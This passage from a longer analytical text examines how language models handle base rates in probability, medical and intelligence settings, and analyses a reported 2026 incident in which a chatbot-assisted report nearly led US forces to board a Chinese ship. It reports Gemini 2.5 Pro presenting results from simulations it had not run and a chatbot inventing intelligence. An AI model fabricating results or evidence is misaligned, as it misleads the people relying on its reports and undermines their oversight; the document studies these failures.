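The officers of June 1980 could also compare the computer's conclusion with raw sensor data that had reached them separately, an advantage that AI could remove. If one model analyses the satellite and radar data and writes a single summary, an error in the model can affect how both are interpreted, so they no longer serve as two nearly independent sources. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the concern that people normally cannot trace how an AI system reached its conclusion, so they cannot be certain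 that its assessment is right. Keeping the raw data on the screen would preserve some of the separate check, as long as someone has time to look at it.

Williams calls for fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental or unauthorised use. Reviewers could give a model realistic false alarms and record how many it classifies as attacks. They would have to simulate attacks to measure how many real ones it would miss, and they would need to run the simulations well away from the live system, at a site like the one NORAD built after November 1979.

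## Language models on probability problems, with and without a stated base rate

Bayes' rule requires a base rate. Some questions state one, as textbook problems do, and a language model only has to use it. Patients' notes and security alerts normally leave it out, so the model has to estimate it. Testing whether a model can use a stated base rate is much easier, because the question has one correct answer, but people easily mistake success on such tests for the ability to estimate a missing base rate.

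Most of the models tested are at least a generation behind today's best, so the results are more useful for finding where errors come from than for estimating how often the best models now make them.

### Problems that state every number

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, ran three experiments, each giving the models less information than the one before. In the first, 15 models answered 16 problems adapted from classic psychology experiments. One problem changed the story of the cab problem but kept its numbers. In a city where 85% of people are short, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that an attacker was tall. The probability that the attacker was tall is again 41%, and Li and Rui accepted answers from 40% to 43%.

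By August 2024, the best models had more or less mastered the standard textbook problem. Of the five strongest, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large solved it every time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved it 86% of the time. Two of the older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, each solved it 2% of the time. Fewer than 35% of people solve it.

Another version kept the arithmetic but changed what the base rate described. Short and tall people were now equally common in the city, but 85% of such attackers were short. People tend to do better when the base rate looks like a cause, but most of the strong models did worse. GPT-4o fell from 100% to 72%, GPT-4 to 67%, Mistral Large to 68% and Claude 3 Opus to 87%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rose slightly. This is probably because the problem now contains two possible base rates, and a model that uses the wrong one (50%)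 gets an answer of 80%.

The strong models did worst, at 39%, on a problem with two witnesses who disagree, but the answer key appears to be wrong. One witness is 80% accurate and says the attacker was tall, and the other is 70% accurate and says short. The likelihood ratios are 4 and 3/7, so the posterior odds are

$$\frac{15}{85} \times 4 \times \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.30,$$

which is a probability of 23%. Li and Rui marked 41% as correct, which is the answer if one ignores the second witness. Some of the "errors" may therefore have been correct answers.

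Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, measured how such errors change as models develop. They put 16 questions to 12 models, 100 times each. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta: a large model from 2023 or 2024, a smaller model of the same generation, and the large model's predecessor. Ten questions tested beliefs, on topics including base rates, sample sizes and the gambler's fallacy. The large models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer these rationally, and 24 points more likely than the smaller models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

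On the other six questions, which tested preferences such as attitudes to risk and delay, the trend reversed. The large models were 23 points less likely than their predecessors, and 33 points less likely than the smaller models, to choose as expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice) requires. One question asked models to choose between a sure $5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000, and then to make the same choice with losses. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave the pair of answers that Bini and colleagues counted as rational. Better probability estimates therefore do not guarantee better decisions about rare events.

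### A stated base rate next to a vivid description

An alert or a patient's history seldom comes with a likelihood ratio. Li and Rui's second experiment, a new version of the lawyer–engineer problem, was closer to that situation because it stated the base rate but not the strength of the evidence. In its fictional setup, psychologists had described 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities. The model read the description of one professor, Jason, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist. Other runs reversed the proportions, with 25 professors in computer science and 75 in the humanities.

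The unknown likelihood ratio of the description cancels, as in the original experiment, so the odds should differ by a factor of 9 (3 divided by 1/3) however Jason is described.

| Description of Jason | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Typical computer scientist | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
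| Typical humanities professor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

When the description was useless, four of the six models used the base rate almost perfectly, unlike people. But when the description fitted a stereotype, the base rate had almost no effect on the answers. GPT-4o gave Jason, who codes and loves puzzles, a 78% chance of being a computer scientist when most of the professors were computer scientists, and 74% when most were not.

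People also underuse the base rate in such problems, but less than GPT-4o did. In the human experiments that Li and Rui collected, people's odds for stereotyped descriptions differed by a factor of about 2 between the two base rates, but the correct factor was 5.44. People therefore gave the base rate about 40% of the correct weight, measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits odds because evidence adds on that scale. GPT-4o gave it about 10% for the computer-science description.

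Changing one word in the prompt fixed the inconsistency. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the answers for the same description became 95% and 67%, and the odds differed by a factor of about 10. Each answer also implies a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the description is for a computer scientist. The original answers imply ratios of 1.2 and 8.5, even though the description is the same, while the new answers both imply about 6. GPT-4o could already apply the rule, but the original wording did not prompt it to. The new answers are consistent but may still be inaccurate, because the ratio of 6 is GPT-4o's own estimate. If the true ratio is 2, both answers are too high.

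Bini and colleagues also used the lawyer–engineer problem, and their result appears to be the opposite. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer in all 100 runs, although all three had failed with the stereotyped Jason, while Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational answer.

The set-up may explain the difference. The prompt in Bini and colleagues' appendix contains both versions of the question, with the same description and the numbers swapped. It instructs the model to treat them separately, but a model given both is very likely to detect that only the numbers have changed. The description was also the original one of Jack, a careful man who likes carpentry, which many textbooks discuss and which was probably in the models' training data. Li and Rui wrote new descriptions and showed the models one version at a time. Like Li and Rui's models, an analyst working through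 a queue of alerts sees one case at a time, with nothing to draw attention to the base rate.

General advice seems to help less than asking a model to calculate. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors, the share of rational answers to the belief questions rose by only 3 percentage points.

Li and Rui suspect that training produces both behaviours. In one common stage, a model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Because every pair contains one of each, the model learns which features distinguish them but gets no information about how common each kind is. Worked mathematics exercises teach it to apply Bayes' rule to questions that look like exercises. Li and Rui did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the word "compute" makes the model write out the steps, and that any model does badly when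 it has to produce a number without them.

### Several pieces of evidence in a row

Investigations usually turn up more than one piece of evidence. The likelihood ratios of independent pieces multiply, and so do any errors in them. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and four independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 5. Together they raise the probability to about 6%. An analyst who mistakenly uses a ratio of 10 for each report will get about 50%.

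Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this kind of updating in five fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They made up the names and numbers so that no model could rely on memory. The prompt stated the prior probability of each class and the exact rules linking each class to experimental results. The model then chose experiments, saw the results and gave its updated probabilities, which the researchers compared with the correct ones.

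Five open-weight models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 4, first had to answer without reasoning. By the end, all five gave the true protein a probability that was on average at least 30 points lower than that given by a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly and chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. In triage, such a model could rank alerts sensibly, but nobody could safely compare its probabilities with an action threshold.

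Three of the five models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. In this mode, their probabilities were almost exactly right regardless of how many experiments they had run, and the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. This supports the simpler explanation of Li and Rui's result. However, the models typically wrote thousands more words checking an answer that was already correct.

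A harder version had rules too complicated for any formula to give the answer, so the usual method is to simulate the process many times on a computer. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the difficulty, but then reported results from simulations it had not run or used approximations that were too crude. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a suitable simulation, and its results matched those of the exact program. The invented simulations are more troubling than the crude approximations because someone who reads a model's report without seeing its work cannot tell that the figures were made up.

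These tests still differ greatly from problems involving rare events. The prior covered only eight classes, the prompt stated every rule, and the experimental results were independent given the protein, unlike news reports that copy one another.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities agree with each other. They used questions about future events, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film will score 95% or higher on a review site. A model that gives this a higher probability than a score of 90% or higher has contradicted itself, and someone could construct a set of bets that it would be sure to lose. When each question came in a separate conversation, nearly every model contradicted itself in more than half of the scenarios for every rule of probability tested. When related questions came in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 3 of 30 scenarios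 and Gemma 4 in only one. Many triage systems would open a new conversation for each alert, and the result suggests that a probability of 5% for one alert and 10% for another may not reflect a real difference between them.

Models can also overreact to the latest data. Bini and colleagues showed six models a chart of 40 past values of a random quantity and asked for forecasts, then revealed the next value and asked again, for five rounds. Each value was a fixed share of the previous one plus random noise. If the share is zero, the latest value is useless for prediction and the best forecast is the long-run average, which is analogous to a base rate. Like people, three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made forecasts that followed the latest value too closely, especially when the share was low and that value was least informative.

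The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made nearly correct forecasts one step ahead but overreacted five steps ahead. Oddly, telling them the mathematical form of the process made their one-step forecasts worse, so more background does not always help.

### When nobody states the base rate

Li and Rui's third experiment left out all the numbers. It described Adam, a graduate student who was curious about plants, loved animals and enjoyed puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be studying agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. In separate prompts, the models also estimated how common each field was, how well Adam resembled its students, and how probable the description was for students inside and outside that field.

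Claude 3 Opus estimated that 2% of American graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science. It put the probability of Adam's description at 75% for those students and 71% for all others, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. These estimates imply about a 2% chance that Adam was in the field, but the model answered 70%, which would require a likelihood ratio of more than 100. The five models in this test gave higher probabilities to rarer fields (correlations of −0.84 to −0.95), and their answers closely followed the ratings of resemblance.

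This shows that the models' figures contradict one another, but not which figure is wrong. A love of animals must be much more common among future vets than among business students, so the likelihood ratio of 1.06 is hard to believe, and the true probability is probably well above 2%. Li and Rui also wrote the description to fit the rarest of the three fields, so the negative correlations do not indicate how well models handle ordinary cases.

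Li and Rui tried to correct base-rate neglect by rewriting the prompt four times, each time pressing harder for Bayes' rule. Only the last version made GPT-4o calculate step by step, and it then used a base rate of 10% to 30% for a field that it had put at 2% to 4% when asked separately. The description had apparently raised the base rate, so it was counted twice, once in the base rate and again as evidence. Asking for the base rate before showing the model the case might prevent this, although Filbry and colleagues' findings suggest that figures from separate conversations may be inconsistent.

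Medicine allows a better test, because research provides reference figures for how common a condition is among similar patients. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 five questions, 100 times each. 553 American practitioners had answered the same questions in a survey by Morgan and colleagues. Four of the questions were short case histories without statistics, and the fifth was the textbook problem about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000.

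| Case | Before the test: reference | GPT-4 | Practitioners | After a positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Textbook problem | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

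The figures for GPT-4 and the practitioners are medians. GPT-4 solved the textbook problem almost without fail. In the case histories its errors had several different causes, which become visible if one works out the likelihood ratio implied by each pair of medians. (This is rough, because the median of a set of ratios need not equal the ratio of two medians.)

In the breast cancer case, GPT-4's final answer of 8% was within the reference range partly because two errors largely cancelled, so checking only that answer would have missed them. Its estimate of 1% before the test was about four times too high. The increase from 1% to 8% implies a likelihood ratio of about 9, while the middle of the reference ranges implies about 25.

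GPT-4 made a different error in the heart case. It gave a good base rate, 3%, but raised its estimate to 69% after a positive test. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 70, when the reference figures imply about 3. Either GPT-4 greatly overrated the test or its second answer barely depended on its first, and we can't tell which from these numbers alone. The negative result gives some support to the second explanation, because the median estimate after it was 5%, higher than before the test, and a negative test should never make a disease more likely.

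The man with foul-smelling urine had no symptoms of infection. He had at most asymptomatic bacteriuria, bacteria in the urine that cause no illness. GPT-4 put his chance of an infection at 26% before any test and 90% after a positive one. If the correct answers are the tops of the two reference ranges, 1% before the test and 8% after it, the likelihood ratio is about 8.6. Correcting only GPT-4's likelihood ratio would lower the 90% to 75%, while correcting only its base rate would lower it to 21%. Most of the error therefore came from the base rate, and better use of Bayes' rule would not have removed it.

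Rodman and colleagues attribute GPT-4's error to the wording of the question, which presented the case as a urinary tract infection. GPT-4 probably took that diagnosis as given, while some of the practitioners recognized that the label was misleading. Security alerts and incident reports also have titles that name the suspected event, so a model triaging them could make the same mistake.

Rodman and colleagues nevertheless report that GPT-4's estimates before the test had a lower average error than the practitioners' in this case, 26 points against 32. GPT-4's median was further from the truth, but half of its answers fell between 20% and 30%, while half of the practitioners' fell between 10% and 50%. That wider spread raised the practitioners' average error. GPT-4's consistency also has a drawback for a triage system, because 100 runs that share a mistaken premise will agree with each other,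 and their agreement adds almost no evidence.

### Reading a probability out of the model

GPT-4 stated its estimates in words, but an estimate can also be taken from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next word. For example, one can ask whether a patient has sepsis, offer "A" for yes and "B" for no, and measure the probability the model gives "A". Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tried this with the records of 660 hospital patients and two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. Doctors had already determined from the charts that 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure.

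The next-word probabilities fell between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient and disease. They were close for sepsis but about three times too high for heart failure. A fixed answer of one third becomes less accurate as the condition gets rarer, and for an event with a base rate of one in a million it would be more than 300,000 times too high. A next-word probability measures how well a word fits the text, which may be unrelated to how many patients are ill.

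The probabilities that the models stated in words were no better than their next-word probabilities at distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it. A useful score should usually be higher for a patient who has the disease than for one who doesn't. On average, the next-word probabilities were higher for the patient with the disease in 49.9% of such pairs and the stated probabilities in 50.9%, about the same as chance.

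The stated probabilities were also erratic. Llama 3's figures for heart failure differed from the observed frequencies by 77 points on average. When the prompt also mentioned the patient's sex, the gap shrank to 1 point. However, a model can appear this well calibrated by giving every patient a figure close to 11%, which would not help decide whom to treat first.

The models did contain useful information about the patients. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the numbers in the language models' last layer, it recognised sepsis almost as well as a program trained on the medical records. Unlike the language models, both programs had learned from the 660 patients how common each disease was. The two language models are small or old, and the prompts gave them laboratory values instead of a doctor's notes, so current models would probably do better. The warning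 about next-word probabilities applies to other models too, because it concerns what those probabilities measure.

### Certainty and the judgement of others

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports five experiments with more than 5,000 trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old models by September 2026. The prompts stated no base rates. In the main reasoning task, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji could then compare the model's final answer with the answer its own estimates implied, so the task measured consistency rather than accuracy.

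Both models came close to the correct answer. Their median initial estimates of the probability that the man was the doctor were about 67% (Claude) and 73% (GPT-4o), and they moved in the right direction. But in at least 99% of trials they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the correct answer 100%, whatever the base rate. Human subjects allowed that a few nurses might perform surgery. Question order also mattered, since Claude's final answer was 100% in all 210 trials where it first estimated the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, and its median was 95% otherwise.

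In this example the rounding does little harm, but for a rare event it would be disastrous. In the first example, with a one-in-a-million event and a 0.1% false-positive rate, about one alarm in 1,011 is real. A model that rounded the false-positive rate down to zero would put the probability that the event was real at 100%. An analyst who writes that harmless activity "never" looks like this has made the same mistake.

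The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to how the models judged other people. After answering a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, each model read about Person X, who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. Human subjects gave Person X median ratings of 3 to 4 on scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice, while GPT-4o gave 2 and Claude gave 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemned Person X for using base rates as the models themselves had just done.

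The models' answers are less inconsistent than they look. If no nurse performs surgery, according to the models' answers in the earlier experiment, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, so neither is more likely to be one and Person X is wrong. This does not excuse the human subjects, who thought that some nurses perform surgery. The charge of inconsistency is more convincing for other occupations that Vitali and Banaji tried, such as butchers, because many people who carve a pig are not butchers, so the base rate matters. The models' answers condemned Person X there too. A model that reviews other analysts' work might therefore mark down a sound base-rate argument when it concerns a sensitive subject such as sex, though nobody has shown this for ordinary alerts.

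### From the textbook to the case file

When a case file never mentions probability, the model has to recognise that the question is partly about frequency, choose a group of comparable cases, supply the rate for that group and judge how strongly the details favour one explanation before it can combine the numbers. Textbook problems test only that last step. A correct answer to the mammogram or cab problem shows that the model can combine the numbers when the wording calls for it.

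Success on problems that state the base rate is little evidence that a model can estimate one itself. On the same day in October 2023, GPT-4 was almost perfect on the textbook problem and overstated the prior odds of a urinary infection by a factor of about 35. Because posterior odds are proportional to prior odds, Bayes' rule carries such an error through in full. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested on proteins did well in 2026, but they were given the prior, so their results don't show whether reasoning also helps a model find an unstated base rate. It may well help, because a model that reasons at length is more likely to take into account how common something is, but it could also produce a careful calculation from a bad starting figure.

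Li and Rui recommend putting the base rate in the prompt. This is sensible for a disease or a common type of alert, where somebody has counted the cases. However, the stereotyped Jason example shows that a model may still give a stated base rate almost no weight unless it is also told to calculate. For an event with no such count, the person writing the prompt can ask for the result under several base rates. With the likelihood ratio of 990 from the first example, the probability of the event after an alarm is about 9% if the base rate is 1 in 10,000, 1% if it is 1 in 100,000 and 0.1% if it is 1 in 1,000,000. Readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on the unknown base rate.

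## The 2026 report of nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the operation, officials discovered that an analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. There is too little public evidence to establish that base-rate neglect was the cause. But the case raises the possibility that a language-model analyst will itself invent the evidence, which textbook questions leave out.

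### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. By their account, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

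CNN did not name its sources, and some details have more support than others. Four sources said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

Lillis and Cohen could not learn what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told them that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. They also did not say what the analyst asked, how long the report circulated or what prompted the late check. The ship's destination is also unknown, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

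The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, but hours later one of its officials gave a general statement, which appears in Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). The official declined to discuss particular reports or plans, but said the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and remains committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence. The Chinese government had not commented by then.

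Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the strike on Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. It is unclear whether an investigation followed.

The senators' letter relies on public reports, and the later news coverage is based on CNN's reporting, so neither adds much evidence that the incident happened as described. Retelling can also make a claim look better supported than it is. For example, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributed the words "entirely false" to CNN's sources, though only one person had used them.

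### What may have gone wrong

CNN described the mistake as a hallucination, meaning that the model presented something false as fact, while the senators called it a "potential" hallucination. The chatbot may have invented the link to nuclear weapons. It may also have matched an intercept to the wrong ship or misread a real entry, since some pumps, valves and metals have both industrial and nuclear uses. Prevention depends on the cause, because asking the chatbot again might expose a random invention, but the same model would probably misread an ambiguous entry every time.

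Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone compared the finding with how rarely ships carry such cargo, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because a news story could easily leave it out. The comparison would also have been difficult, because although very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, the share is presumably higher among ships that intelligence analysts are watching during a war, and nobody outside the military knows by how much.

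The report's format may have done the most damage. Military officials trust standard intelligence reports, and readers of this one apparently had no sign that a chatbot had made the crucial judgement. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear cargo, and analysts using the usual methods wrongly report it on one harmless ship in 10,000. A reader who assumes the report was produced that way should put the probability of nuclear cargo at about 50%. If a chatbot makes that mistake for one harmless ship in 100, the probability is at most about 1%. A commander could therefore use the correct base rate and still be 50 times too confident. The error would be in the likelihood ratio, so reminding the commander that nuclear smuggling is rare would not fix it.

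If boarding a harmless Chinese ship would be as bad as letting real components through, boarding is justified only when the probability that the ship is carrying them is above 50%. Preparing to board is justified at a lower probability, though the ship's crew may notice aircraft overhead. Reading the original intelligence on the manifest would have been worthwhile even at a tiny probability. A ship also allows more time for checking than a missile does. Yet according to CNN, officials looked closely at the report only when the operation was about to start.

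### The limit set by a model's own errors

Imagine that a model reads the files on many ships and reports which ones are carrying nuclear components. Let *h* be the share of harmless ships for which it invents such cargo. The probability that it reports a harmless ship is then at least *h*, since errors in the files can only add to the model's own. The probability that it reports a ship with real components is at most 1. So

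$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{harmless})} \le \frac{1}{h},$$

and the posterior odds cannot exceed the prior odds divided by *h*.

With an *h* of 1% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the posterior odds are at most 100 to 9,999, or a probability of just under 1%. Counting ships gives the same answer. Among a million ships, 100 carry components. At best, the model reports all 100, but it also reports 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ships.

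| Base rate | Highest possible posterior, *h* = 1% | *h* = 0.1% | *h* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Better intelligence does not raise this limit. An intercepted call in which the captain names the cargo might have a likelihood ratio of a million. But a commander who sees only the model's account of the call cannot tell whether the model invented it, so the ratio is still at most 100. Listening to the recording removes the limit, because the commander no longer relies on the model's account.

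Improving the sensors also helps little while the model causes most of the false reports. The detector in the first example had a likelihood ratio of 990. If a model with an *h* of 1% passes on its alarms, the model reports an alarm that the detector never gave in 1% of harmless cases, and the detector gives a false alarm in nearly another 0.1%. The ratio falls to about 90. Halving the detector's false-positive rate would double the ratio without the model, but with the model it raises the ratio only to 94.

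In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski made a related argument about searching the daily news for an event that happens a few times a decade, or on about one day in 1,000. He supposed that language models miss a real event 1% of the time and report one that did not happen 1% of the time. On any given day, the chance of a correct report is then 0.099% and the chance of a false one is 0.999%, so about ten reports in eleven are false. People can check each report against its source, but Kucharski pointed out that this soon uses up the time saved if the models are looking for many kinds of rare event. Checking is still worth the time for a single report that could lead to a clash with China.

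Kucharski took the 1% from a ranking of how often models make something up when they summarise short documents. That figure is a poor estimate of *h* for a particular event, because most invented details concern something else. A model that gets a date wrong in one summary in 100 may almost never invent a nuclear shipment. But a leading question can make a particular invention much more likely. An analyst who asks whether a manifest could include parts for a weapons programme has already named the suspected answer, just as the question put to GPT-4 named a urinary infection.

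*h* must also be the rate for a whole case, not for a single document. If a model reads 20 documents about each ship and has a 0.1% chance of inventing nuclear cargo from each, independently, *h* is about 2%. At that rate, a model that screened 300 potential threats a day would raise about six false alarms daily.

By the rule of three, a team would need to test 30,000 harmless cases without a single invention to show with 95% confidence that *h* is no higher than 0.01%. The Chinese ship incident can't be used to estimate *h*, because it is one known failure among an unknown number of reports. One of CNN's sources said that such hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but the public doesn't know how many there were, how many AI-assisted reports were right, or how many real shipments analysts missed.

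### Two sources read by one model

The chatbot drew on both open sources and signals intelligence, and a reader could easily have taken their agreement as confirmation. If each source has a likelihood ratio of 100 and the two are independent, the combined ratio is 10,000, which would raise a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to 50%. Petrov's colleagues could hope for a separate check from radar, which sunlight on clouds would not affect. Two documents that pass through one model lack that protection because the model can misread both in the same way.

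Suppose the model mistakes an ordinary machine part in a harmless ship's manifest for a nuclear component. Because of that mistake, it takes a vague intercept about "the equipment" as confirmation half the time. The intercept's likelihood ratio is then at most 2, and the probability of nuclear cargo is at most 2% instead of 50%. If the model misreads the whole file in the same way for a share *c* of harmless ships, the likelihood ratio for the whole file is at most 1/*c*, however many documents it contains.

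Having a separate reader judge each source before seeing the other reader's judgement would restore some independence. The readers could be two people or two different models. But models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, so agreement between them is probably weaker evidence than the calculation for independent readers implies.

Sources can also share an origin before any model reads them, as when ten news sites repeat one agency story. Treating such reports as independent counts the same evidence several times. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (November 2026), Shao, Rezaei and Kamali tested how well four models handle this. They wrote 2,976 artificial problems in which two independent sources each gave three reports about an unknown yes-or-no fact. The base rate was 25%, 50% or 75%, and each report was right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between errors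 in reports from the same source and told the models what it was.

The table below shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column applies these values to a case where the base rate is 50% and all six reports favour "yes".

| Correlation between one source's reports | Three agreeing reports are worth | Correct probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
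| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 78% |

Engineers often try to prevent double counting by telling a model to count each source once. In this case that gives 78% in every row, which is correct only when the reports are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems where the reports were independent, which raised the average squared distance between their answers and the correct probability by 0.044. That corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The increase is almost exactly the error the rule produces when followed exactly, so both models must have been nearly correct without it.

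The weaker models responded differently. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the same 744 problems, yet its answers improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 became less accurate when one source's reports were independent or weakly correlated, and more accurate when they were strongly correlated. A rule against double counting can therefore make a model discount related reports too much, so a team would have to test the rule on the model it plans to use.

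The two strongest models' results are impressive, but the ship was a harder problem. Real case files seldom state how far their sources depend on each other, and Shao and colleagues cite research showing that a model can recognise that sources share an origin without taking it into account. The base rates in their test were never low. The reports were also simple answers that left little to misread, so the test could not reveal the errors a model makes when interpreting a manifest or an intercept.

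### What a human reviewer adds

Officials caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, but how much protection human review gives depends on what the reviewer reads. For example, a model's report might have a 1% chance of being true. A reviewer who reads only the polished text might approve 98% of true reports and 90% of false ones. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, so it barely changes the probability. A reviewer who opens the original documents might still approve 98% of true reports but only 5% of false ones. Approval then raises the probability to about 16%, which justifies further investigation but is well below the 50% threshold for boarding.

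Reviewers may also adopt a tool's errors. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, a diagnostic program's bias and its users' base-rate neglect reinforced each other. Participants judged each patient from ten vague symptoms, saw the program's advice and then judged again, so the researchers could distinguish people who dropped a correct judgement because of bad advice from people who kept a wrong one despite good advice. They looked for base-rate neglect in how often participants chose each disease. Someone who used base rates would choose a cold most often and dengue least.

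Training the program on balanced data could reduce base-rate neglect, and participants who used that version got better over time at judging when to rely on its advice. A reviewer with little sense of how rare nuclear cargo is may have no reason to object when a tool reports it too often, and seeing many such reports could make the cargo seem even more common.

Asking reviewers to write down their own view before seeing the model's is a sensible precaution, because it shows when they change their minds. It is unlikely to be enough, since the study's participants did this and the biases still interacted. However, the study is only loosely comparable to military analysis, because its participants were not experts and its program only chose between three diseases, whereas a chatbot can write a persuasive explanation. Professionals who have seen many false alarms might make the opposite mistake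 and dismiss a real one.

Several of CNN's sources thought that young analysts were more likely to trust AI tools uncritically, and some older officials said that AI had increased the pressure to produce intelligence quickly. Lillis and Cohen also found that the government has no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. It is not known whether a fully staffed office would have been involved in checking the nuclear cargo report.

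The senators want standards strong enough that no intelligence report in circulation contains an AI-generated error. Testing could not confirm this, because even a clean record only sets an upper limit on the error rate. It would be more practical to require every report to mark the claims that came from a model and link each one to the original document. Readers would then know which claims to read with the model's error rate in mind, and could check the most important ones.

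## Medical emergency triage by language models

The public knows of one false report about a Chinese ship and almost nothing about the other reports written in the same way. Medicine is easier to study because doctors can agree in advance which patients need emergency care, and researchers can then count a model's mistakes. In 2026, one such count started an argument about why a chatbot had told patients to wait when they needed a hospital. The chatbot may have underestimated the danger or required too much certainty before sending anyone to hospital. The test may also have distorted its answers.

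### The ChatGPT Health test

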